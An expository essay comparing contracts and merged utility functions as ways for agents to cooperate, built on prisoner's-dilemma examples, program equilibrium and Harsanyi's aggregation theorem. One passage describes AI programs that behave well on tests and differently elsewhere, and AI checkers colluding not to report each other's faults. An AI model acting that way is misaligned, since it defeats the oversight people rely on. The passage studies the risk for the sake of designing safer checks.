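# Binding agreements and merged objectives: two ways to coordinate agents with different goals

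## Two ways for separate agents to cooperate

Agents with different goals can cooperate in two ways. They can keep their own goals and enter a binding agreement, such as a supply contract or a treaty, that something other than their goodwill makes them keep. Or they can adopt a merged objective, a single goal that all of them or one joint decision-maker then pursues. This goal is usually a weighted sum of their original goals. Companies adopt a merged objective when they merge, and states do so when they federate, though federating is rarer than signing a treaty.

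Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list, compared the overhead of trading with that of merging. Two corporations that trade have to bargain, pay to enforce their contracts, and miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases what economists call agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a business have different aims from its owners.

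Dai suggested that two AIs would face the same choice, but with different drawbacks to each option. Each AI has a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the agent wants them. The two could build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of both functions and hand it everything they know and own. This joint successor would have no private aims to hold in check, so the agency costs would not recur. The original AIs would only have to verify once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. In a note for decision theorists, he added that the AIs would combine their beliefs about the world as well as their utilities.

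He concluded from this, conditionally, that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into one. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves could all adopt the same combined function instead. They would need someone, such as a trusted third party, to confirm that everybody had done so, and the process may therefore stop at two blocs, when no third party remains. The message is conjecture and has no model or evidence about companies or AIs, though other people have since built longer arguments on the same idea. Its account of costs is the useful part, and a very small example can show where those costs come from.

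### One dilemma, solved twice

Two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*An introduction to game theory* (Osborne, 2000) uses these numbers for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects in separate cells can each inform on the other. The payoffs are values of the players' utility functions. For the moment only their order matters, so 3 is better than 2, but by no particular amount.

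If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A defects whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both get 1 when they could have had 2 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no agent can do better without another doing worse. A situation like this, where each agent gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if none cooperates than if all do, is called a social dilemma.

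Ordinary exchange has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each does better by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does, so they don't trade and both end up with the color they like less. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, were studying non-cooperative games, in which the players have no way to make a binding agreement.

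A and B could sign a court-enforced contract under which a player who defects pays the other an amount *t*. (A transfer that depends on what the agents do is called a side payment.) If B cooperates, A now gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases when *t* exceeds 1. The players don't have to like or trust each other, or change what they want. But the payoffs now have to be more than a ranking, because *t* must be in the same units, such as money.

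Instead of signing a contract, the players can change their goals so that both want the largest total. Osborne (2023), in *Solution manual for An Introduction to Game Theory*, calculates that the total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one defects, and 2 if both defect. A therefore gets a larger total by cooperating whether B cooperates (4 rather than 3) or defects (3 rather than 2), with no court or payment. This holds generally because, as Tilley (1999) explains in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, a prisoner's dilemma needs two players who rank the outcomes differently, and players who share one goal never do.

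A contract can produce the same behavior as a merged objective. When *t* is 1.5, A's payoffs under the contract are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1.5 when only one player defects, and 1 for mutual defection, which is half the total in every case. A selfish player under this contract therefore ranks the outcomes exactly as a player with the merged objective would, and an observer could not tell them apart by watching them play. If the court stops enforcing the contract, the players under it go back to defecting, while the merged players keep cooperating. The merged players would also keep pursuing their shared objective if adopting it was a mistake, because they no longer have the old goals that would make them regret it.

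Partial merging lies between the two. Each agent keeps its own goal but gives some weight to the other's payoff. Let A maximise its own payoff plus α times B's. In this game, cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 2, whatever B has chosen, so A cooperates when 2α is more than 1, or α is more than one half. Osborne gets the same threshold from the full table. Below one half, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At exactly one half, all four outcomes are Nash equilibria, and above it only mutual cooperation is. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If A gave up 1 and B gained only 1.1, α would have to be more than nine-tenths for A to cooperate.

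| Outcome | A's own payoff | With payment *t* | Sum of payoffs | Own payoff plus α times B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 2α |
| Only A defects | 3 | 3 − *t* | 3 | 3 |
| Only B defects | 0 | *t* | 3 | 3α |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + α |

More concern for the other player does not always improve the outcome. In another of Osborne's exercises, two people board a bus with two cramped seats side by side. If they are selfish, both sit. If they care about each other's comfort, and out of politeness would rather stand than sit while the other stands, their altruism creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both stand and are less comfortable than if they had been selfish.

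Tilley shows that a small change in how two players weigh each other's interests can create a prisoner's dilemma. They cannot face one while each gives equal weight to their own money and to the other's satisfaction from money. He then changes the weights to 0.45 for oneself and 0.55 for the other and gives them a new game. If both hold on, they get $20 each. If both yield, they get $19 each. If only one yields, that player gets nothing and the other gets $40. Judged by these weights, each does better to yield whatever the other does (22 against 20 if the other holds on, 19 against 18 if the other yields), so both yield and get $19. Agents with a great deal of goodwill can still rank outcomes differently, which is all a dilemma requires.

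### What counts as merging

People use "merging" to mean caring about another agent's payoff, sharing payoffs, or handing decisions to one agent. Agents can easily do one of these without the others.

Economists call caring about another's payoff altruism. In CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a person is altruistic if benefits to others raise their own utility. Unlike altruism, sharing payoffs changes only what a person gets, not what they want, and it may or may not be enough to make them cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma above it is enough, because pooling the payoffs and splitting them equally gives each player the same payoffs as the contract with *t* at 1.5.

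Sharing the proceeds equally fails to produce cooperation in a joint project from Université Paris 1's *Intro Game Theory 2025* (2025), a set of tutorial exercises. Two people each choose an effort between 0 and 1. The project is worth three times the product of their efforts, and they split this equally, but each bears a cost equal to the square of their own effort. With efforts *x* and *y*, the person who chooses *x* ends up with 1.5*xy* − *x*², so their best reply to any *y* is 0.75*y*. The best reply to full effort is three-quarters, the best reply to three-quarters is nine-sixteenths, and so on toward zero. The only Nash equilibrium is no effort by either person, although full effort by both would leave each with 0.5. Each person bears the whole cost of working a little harder but receives only half of the value it adds. Splitting the costs as well would solve this problem, but effort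 is hard to measure and even harder to share.

Suppose both agents now want to maximize the total, 3*xy* − *x*² − *y*². Each agent's best reply is then one and a half times the partner's effort, up to the ceiling of 1, so from any start above zero, repeated best replies lead both to full effort. Zero effort by both is still an equilibrium, because effort by one agent alone produces nothing. A single decision-maker choosing both efforts would choose full effort for both immediately.

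Tilley describes a purer case of the same problem. Two players can match their choices in either of two ways, and each gets $9 if they do. If they do not, one gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players each have one choice that is best whatever the other does, and those choices match. Players who weigh both payoffs equally see two equally good ways to match and have no reason to expect one rather than the other, so they may fail to coordinate even though they share a goal.

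A single owner doesn't supply a shared goal either. Osborne describes two merging firms that have used different computer technologies. As divisions of one company, both do better if they use the same technology, but each prefers its own. Head office can impose one, but the managers on the losing side still prefer the other, and this may affect what they report and how they work. Dai counts agency costs against corporate mergers for this reason. Ownership mainly settles who decides what a contract leaves open, and doesn't change anyone's utility function. Dai's joint successor is a special case because its makers build the authority and the goal together.

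### What the two solutions take for granted

The example table assumes that enforcement is free, that the agents can see each other's choices, and that they agree on the units for measuring outcomes. In practice, the value of a binding agreement or a merged objective depends on who enforces the agreement, who verifies that the parties have done what they claim, who sets the weights, and what happens when circumstances change.

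Enforcing an agreement requires finding out who broke it, so a contract can substitute for a merger only to the extent that someone can detect breaches. Nine years before his message about AIs, Dai (1999) wrote *Re: Merge Intel & Microsoft* as part of a debate over whether the two companies should merge. He suggested that they might already have some of the benefits of a merger through reciprocal agreements to lower prices, either as explicit contracts or as tit for tat. Robin Hanson (1999), replying under the same title, thought such an agreement would be hard to monitor and subject to the pressures that break up cartels. Neither of them had data to support his view.

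Contracts over joint actions are also burdensome to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that an agent must specify which contracts it would enter for every combination of actions in every state. Agents also sign only contracts that benefit them, so, as *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) notes, agreements that only bind actions can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome that falls short of the highest total payoff. If a step would lower A's payoff by 1 and raise B's by 5, A will not promise to take it for nothing. A payment from B would fix that, but Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, proved that binding offers of side payments do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when the players know everything and contracts cost nothing.

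Merged goals are harder to check than payments. Suppose B really adopts the total as its goal and A only claims to. B cooperates, A defects, and B gets 0, which is the worst payoff in the table and less than B would have received if nobody had attempted a merger.

The weights matter just as much. If A's utility has weight *w* and B's has weight 1 − *w*, mutual cooperation scores 2 and A defecting alone scores 3*w*. Once *w* passes two-thirds, a faithful joint decision-maker has A defect and B cooperate, and B would have done better to stay out. Rescaling has the same effect as reweighting. Multiplying all of A's utilities by 4 leaves A's own ranking unchanged, but an unweighted sum then also favours A's lone defection, by 12 to 10. *Gains from trade*, a post about a project at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, reports that a weighted sum had seemed the obvious way to combine utility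 functions, but that every way of choosing the weights had problems.

Finally, changed circumstances affect a contract and a merged objective differently. If the reward for defecting alone rises from 3 to 3.8 after the players have fixed *t* at 1.5, A can defect against a cooperating B, pay *t*, and keep 2.3, which is more than A gets by cooperating. Mutual cooperation is then no longer an equilibrium, and the parties must renegotiate. Players with a merged objective keep cooperating, because their total is 4 if both cooperate and 3.8 if one defects. However, they have no such occasion to renegotiate the weights. If A's resources later grow tenfold, the objective still gives A the weight set at the merger, and if a joint successor holds everything, A has nothing left to bargain with.

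## What game theory shows about binding agreements

An agent can gain by giving up options, as Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) traces the study of commitment devices back to him. A commitment device is anything that prevents an agent from later breaking a commitment, or leaves it worse off if it does.

A player can gain by making it impossible to back down. In one game, two people, A and B, want the same indivisible thing. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, each gets 0. Suppose A hires a representative with irrevocable instructions to insist, and B learns of it. B now gets 2 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so B yields and A gets 3.

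In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-sided commitment doesn't help. If A irrevocably commits to cooperating, B defects and A gets 0. A needs to commit to cooperating on condition that B makes the same commitment. An ordinary contract does this, since it binds neither party until both sign.

Game theorists divide their subject by whether players can make binding agreements. In a cooperative game, players can make any agreement, and everyone is assumed to keep it. Game theorists then study what each group could secure by acting together and how its members will divide it. In a non-cooperative game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has force only if keeping it is each player's best choice. Research on commitment devices adds the contract to a non-cooperative game as an extra move, to examine whether selfish players would choose to sign it.

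### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Conditional promises can easily contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players promise to match the other's choice, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the promises. If one player promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of choices satisfies both promises.

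Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment, rather than on the resulting action. In their example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer whose type the other side can see. Tough lawyers always fight. Flexible lawyers cooperate if the other side also has a flexible lawyer, and fight otherwise. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, both cooperate. If one spouse switches to a tough lawyer, or fights without a lawyer, the other's flexible lawyer fights back. With the payoffs from the earlier table, the spouse who switched or fought gets 1 instead of 2.

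Their general result is a folk theorem, the usual name for a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The best-known folk theorems concern repeated games, in which players can punish a defection later. Kalai and colleagues need no repetition. They prove that for any two-player game with finitely many choices, a single set of devices can support every pair of payoffs that meets two conditions:

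- The payoffs are feasible, meaning that some lottery over the game's outcomes would give them to the players on average.
- The payoffs are individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other were trying to hold its payoff down.

In the prisoner's dilemma that floor is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least 1. So the players can reach 2 each, or an average of 2.5 for A and 1 for B if they toss a coin between mutual cooperation and A defecting alone.

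The proof builds the devices explicitly. Each player submits a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the proposed lotteries match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. A player who picks its number at random makes that fractional part random whatever the other player picks, so neither can bias the draw. If the proposed lotteries differ, both players take their fallback actions, which each has chosen to hold the other to its floor, so neither can gain by proposing a different lottery.

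The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, that each device can respond to the other, and that nobody can revoke a device once it is chosen. The devices cover every case that can arise, which few written contracts do. Using them is voluntary, since either player can still play the original game without committing. With more than two players, the result still holds if those who punish a deviator can coordinate their punishment. The theorem shows what enforcement could achieve, but Kalai and colleagues call their devices mathematical constructs and leave open which ones exist in practice and who would build them.

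### Programs that read one another

One way to build such devices is with software. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

His program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the text of the two players' programs, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each gets 2. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program defects, so A gets at most 1. Each player therefore does best to submit the program if the other does, even though they play the game only once.

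Tennenholtz extends the construction to any finite game with any number of players, replacing defection with whatever action punishes the deviator most. This supports every individually rational payoff that the players can reach by randomizing independently. It doesn't give them a shared lottery, which can leave them with lower payoffs. In one game that Kalai and colleagues examine, the two players can get equal payoffs of at most 3⅛ each with Tennenholtz's programs, but can get 5 each with the devices that have a shared lottery.

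The equilibrium is also very fragile. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other writes it in Python, the programs defect against each other. A player could add a list of acceptable variants, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the exact-copy program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs.

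It would be better for a program to respond to what the other program does than to how it is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its action, but if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither finishes.

#### FairBot and proof

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

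What happens when two FairBots meet is less obvious. If neither finds a proof, both defect, and that seems perfectly consistent. In fact they cooperate, and the argument has four steps:

1. Let X be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If a proof of X exists, each FairBot has the proof it needs, so both cooperate and X is true. One can prove this conditional just by reading the two programs, without knowing whether a proof of X exists.
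3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.
4. So a proof of X exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on the programs having the same text, so FairBots written in different programming languages can cooperate. They can also use different formal systems, within limits. The idealized version allows proofs of any length, but Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proof searches, which shows that computable programs can cooperate this way too.

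FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, but FairBot and PrudentBot pass. To verify that FairBot would defect, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's proof search fails, which requires a slightly stronger proof system.

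#### Simulation that stops

Proofs about an opponent's behavior are hard to find if the opponent is, for example, a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that simulates its opponent instead of searching for a proof. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's action. The chance of cooperating immediately keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

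Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 0.1. The first may run the second, which may run the first, and so on, but at every level there is a one-in-ten chance that the program cooperates without running the other. On average, this happens after nine nested simulations. Each program then copies the cooperation of the one it ran, so the original pair cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

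Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only with probability ε. With the payoffs in the earlier table, the defector earns 1 + 2ε on average, or 1.2 when ε is 0.1, compared with 2 for cooperating. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so Oesterheld's program is slightly easier to exploit, though it is also easier to run.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program cooperates whether it acts immediately or copies FairBot's move, which is enough to apply Löb's theorem again.

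| Program | Against its own rule in another language | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε |

A third player makes simulation much harder. Each program now has two others to run, and each of those may run two more, so with a small ε the number of simulations can grow without end. Running only one opponent, chosen at random, limits the number but can leave a program unable to determine whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which player 1 can punish either of the other two. If player 2 defects in a simulation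 run by player 1's program, that program can't determine which of them to punish, because player 2 may only be punishing player 3 for defecting in a nested simulation.

The solution is to give all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers. A program can then control how many levels deep its simulations go, so it can simulate all the others and still finish. Simulation-based programs can then support any feasible payoffs that leave every player strictly above its floor. Without shared randomness, they can't support all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can.

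### How much the programs need to see

All these results assume that each program can read all of the other's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a model without this assumption, in which a program receives only a probability for each program it might be facing.

Partial information about an opponent's program can be provably useless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. A player can then defect without triggering any response, so the only outcomes that players can sustain without randomizing between programs are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means everyone defects. Testing a program is a practical example. If the program can distinguish tests from real use,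 it can behave well on the tests and differently elsewhere, so the tests can't support an agreement.

Duclaux and colleagues also calculated the equilibria among eight simple programs, including a bounded FairBot, which has a limit on the length of its proofs. With full transparency, they found equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with full defection, and one in which both players cooperated 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player used the bounded FairBot at least one-ninth of the time. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common, and every population ended up cooperating fully.

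Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased, where transparency is the share of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the information removes. In tests using signals about how programs behave, with programs that cooperate only if they are at least 80% confident of facing a suitable partner, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, while every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. For programs that require only 50% confidence, the threshold was 0.14 with signals about behavior and 0.07 with signals about code. Programs that require certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

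The exact thresholds are tentative. They depend on eight hand-picked programs, and some outcomes depend on whether a program can prove, within its own limit on proof length, that another program's search failed, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that it can't. When they assumed that it can, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

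The logical results are more certain, because Duclaux and colleagues checked them in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. AI models wrote most of the 159,000 lines. In one result, the bounded FairBot plays against its mirror image, a program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The bounded FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. An agent that trusts by default can therefore lose to one that distrusts by default, even though both read the same code and search equally hard for proofs.

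Duclaux and colleagues call the cooperation in their model collusion because they are thinking of AI systems assigned to check one another. Two such systems could make a binding agreement not to report each other's faults. The researchers suggest that designers of such checks should control how much the systems can learn about each other.

### Paying for cooperation

Agents can also use money to change each other's incentives. Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that if bargaining is costless and everyone's rights are clear, the parties will agree on whatever arrangement creates the most total value. Suppose a rancher's cattle do $50 of damage to a farmer's crops, and a $30 fence would prevent it. The fence gets built whether or not the rancher is liable for the damage, and liability only determines which of them pays for it. Coase stressed that real bargaining is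 costly, so in practice the law often affects what happens.

The contract between A and B in the earlier example is a bargain of this kind, but it matters how the players arrive at it. Jackson and Wilkie's 2005 theorem concerns players who each make binding promises of payment on their own, at the same time, before they play. In some prisoner's dilemmas, these players cannot secure cooperation by promising to reward each other for it.

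Suppose a lone defector in the earlier table gets 3.8 instead of 3, and each player promises to pay the other player 2 for cooperating. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. When both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2.

A can do better by instead promising to return anything B pays, which cancels B's offer, and to pay B 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects. A now prefers to defect whatever B does. B knows this and can get 1.1 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. A ends up with 3.8 − 1.1 = 2.7, which is more than 2.

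B could do the same to A, so either player can get almost 2.8 by offering only slightly more than 1. Mutual cooperation produces only 4 in total, so no division of it can give both players that much, and no pair of promises that leads to mutual cooperation is stable. This result depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets 3, as in the original table, the same strategy would earn a player slightly less than 2, and the players can sustain cooperation by promising each other exactly 1.

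The problem is that A can change the arrangement alone. Putting all the payments in one contract that takes effect only when both players sign solves this, because A then can't add the clause about handing money back unless B agrees. Each player gets 2 if both sign and 1 if either refuses, so each does best to sign if the other does.

This works less well with three players. Suppose a contribution costs the contributor 10 and gives everyone, including the contributor, 6. Nobody contributes alone, because that means losing 4. If all three sign a contract to contribute, each gets 18 − 10 = 8. But if one stays out and the other two go ahead, those two get 2 each and the outsider gets 12. A contract that lapses unless all three sign may not prevent this, because once somebody has refused, the other two still gain by signing a smaller contract, and the one who refused may be counting on that.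 To rule this out, the two would have to commit beforehand not to go ahead without the third.

### Choosing among agreements

The folk theorems allow so many agreements that they don't predict which one the players will reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's payoff could be anything between 1 and 2.5. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by offering a contract that the other won't sign. If two players use programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, and the programs propose different divisions, the players will punish each other even though both want to cooperate.

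Kalai and colleagues describe a buyer and a seller in an office full of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the two would probably fail without talking. They answer that people do talk first, and that even non-binding talk is usually enough for them to settle on one contract.

That is convincing if the parties care much more about agreeing than about the terms, but less so in the game of insisting and yielding, where each player would use the conversation to argue for its own side. Kalai and colleagues suggest a contract that acts as a fair coin. Each player seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. If the numbers match, A insists and B yields, and if they differ, B insists and A yields. Either player can guarantee an average of 2.5 by choosing at random. But the players first have to agree to use a fair coin, and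 one who expects to win the argument may not want to. Commitment devices solve the problem of trust, but the players still have to bargain over how to divide the payoffs.

#### Races to commit first

When the terms of an agreement are still open, each player has a reason to commit before the other. In the insisting game, whoever commits first to insisting gets 3, but if both commit at the same moment, both get 0. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents able to bind themselves could be drawn into doing so very early, before they have thought carefully. Waiting to learn more is dangerous, because an agent may learn that another has already committed and that its own best response is to give in.

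B could make a conditional commitment to insist against anyone who has committed unconditionally to insisting, and to accept a fair coin toss with anyone else. A would then get 0 by committing to insist and 2.5 by agreeing to the coin toss, so A would have no reason to hurry to commit.

B's policy deters A only if A can foresee it. If A has already committed, B gets 0 by following the policy, when it could have had 2 by yielding. The policy is itself an early commitment, and it relies on a judgement about what is fair. If A thinks its greater need entitles it to better odds, and commits to refusing anything less, the two policies are incompatible and both players get nothing. The folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because the players in their model choose their devices simultaneously, so nobody can commit first.

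### When agents know different things

So far the players have known each other's payoffs. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) studied a case where they don't. A seller knows the lowest price they would accept for an object, and a buyer knows the highest price they would pay, but neither knows the other's figure. They should trade whenever the buyer's figure is higher. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the ranges of possible figures overlap, no rule can ensure this while also keeping trade voluntary, needing no outside subsidy, and preventing either side from gaining by misreporting its figure.

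The buyer gains by understating the object's value, and the seller gains by overstating its cost. To remove both incentives, a rule would have to charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither side's report affected its own price. But whenever the value exceeded the cost, the seller would receive more than the buyer paid, and someone else would have to cover the difference.

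Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best rule that needs no subsidy lets them trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least a quarter. They miss seven-sixteenths of the worthwhile trades, but because those are the least valuable ones, they still get about 84% of the possible gains. Even a court that enforces contracts perfectly can't recover the rest, because these trades fail before there is a contract to enforce.

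Conditional commitments alone can't recover it either. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers players who make such commitments after learning their private information. The payoffs they can reach are exactly the feasible ones that are individually rational and give nobody a reason to misrepresent what they know. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies to those same payoffs.

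Commitments help when the players' interests agree. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and it takes two people to dig it up. Each person lives at one of the places and knows whether the treasure is there, but they can't talk. If they each choose where to go, they find it at most two-thirds of the time. If they instead choose commitment devices that respond to each other, they always find it, because each person's choice of device reveals what that person knows.

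In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a different device for agents with conflicting interests. The agents are computer programs that can read one another and can commit to revealing private information only under certain conditions. For example, a seller's program could reveal its true cost only to a buyer's program that reveals its true value in return and is bound to split the difference. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that gives sufficient conditions for such agents to reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result doesn't apply here because an agent that reveals its information in a verifiable form can't misreport it. A human seller, by contrast, usually can't prove the lowest price they would accept.

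Revealing information can also be risky if no deal follows. A buyer who wants to check a secret before paying for it has no reason to pay after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun (2025) suggest in *Conditional Recall* that an AI agent could commit to forgetting the secret unless it buys. The agent would run inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a computation and lets outsiders verify what code is running. The seller would have to trust that hardware, and researchers have already extracted secrets from such systems by observing their timing and memory use.

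## What theory shows about merged objectives

Agents with a merged objective don't need policing, because none of them wants to deviate from it. But they have to agree on what the objective is. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under a few assumptions, the merged objective must be a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions.

### Why the objective is a weighted sum

Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives a compact version. For two parties and a joint decision-maker, the assumptions are:

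- Each party ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- The decision-maker also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
- If both parties are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the decision-maker.

The decision-maker's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parties' functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. These assumptions alone allow negative weights, because a decision-maker that wanted A to do well and B to do badly would still be indifferent whenever both parties were. Requiring the decision-maker to side with one party whenever the other is indifferent rules out negative weights. The result also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities.

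The prisoner's dilemma from earlier shows why other formulas fail. Suppose one coin toss decides which player defects alone (3, 0 or 0, 3), and another decides between mutual cooperation and mutual defection (2, 2 or 1, 1). Each player expects 1.5 from either toss, so the decision-maker must be indifferent too. The sum of the payoffs meets this requirement because it averages 3 in both tosses. If the parties instead want to protect whoever does worse, they might tell the decision-maker to maximize the smaller payoff. The smaller payoff averages 0 in the first toss and 1.5 in the second, so the decision-maker would prefer the second. It would even choose a certain 1.4 for each player over the first toss, although both players would prefer the toss.

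The general proof assumes that the decision-maker is indifferent between two lotteries whenever both parties are. Its score for a lottery can therefore depend only on the parties' two expected utilities. Because the decision-maker maximizes expected utility, its score for a fair coin toss between two lotteries must be the average of its scores for the two. Plotted against the parties' expected utilities, scores with this property lie on a plane, so the score is a weighted sum of those utilities plus a constant.

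Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derive a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities without assuming that a joint decision-maker maximizes expected utility. They consider policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions, and suppose that the parties can pick one of several policies at random. If each policy is plotted as a point showing two parties' expected utilities, randomizing fills in the straight lines between the points, so the resulting shape has no dents. Every point on the outer edge of such a shape is the farthest point in some direction, and that direction gives the weights. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore always maximizes some weighted sum, whether or not its designers intended it to.

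Small violations of the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem change its conclusion only slightly. Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if a decision-maker violates the Pareto conditions by no more than a given margin, its utility function stays within half that margin of a weighted sum. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended the theorem in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* to parties who can't compare every pair of lotteries. Each party then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and the decision-maker needs a set of rules for combining them.

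Harsanyi thought his theorem gave a new foundation to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total welfare. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem was hardly relevant to social ethics, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount. The theorem's utility functions represent which gambles each party would accept, so their sum need not measure anyone's welfare. Parties who only want a workable merger can accept this, but they can't use the theorem to find fair weights.

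### Who sets the weights

Any positive weights satisfy the theorem, so the parties must choose the weights on some other basis. Suppose A and B each have a project that they value at the square root of the resources it receives. Separately, A has 64 units and B has 16, which give them utilities of 8 and 4. If they merge, they stop duplicating work and have 100 units in total. A joint decision-maker then divides the units so that the ratio of A's utility to B's equals the ratio of A's weight to B's.

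With equal weights, each project gets 50 units, so A would do better to keep its 64. If the weights are set by power, in proportion to what each party owns, A's weight is 0.8. A's project then gets 94 units and B's gets 6, so B would rather stay out. Both gain only if A's weight is between about 0.57 and 0.70.

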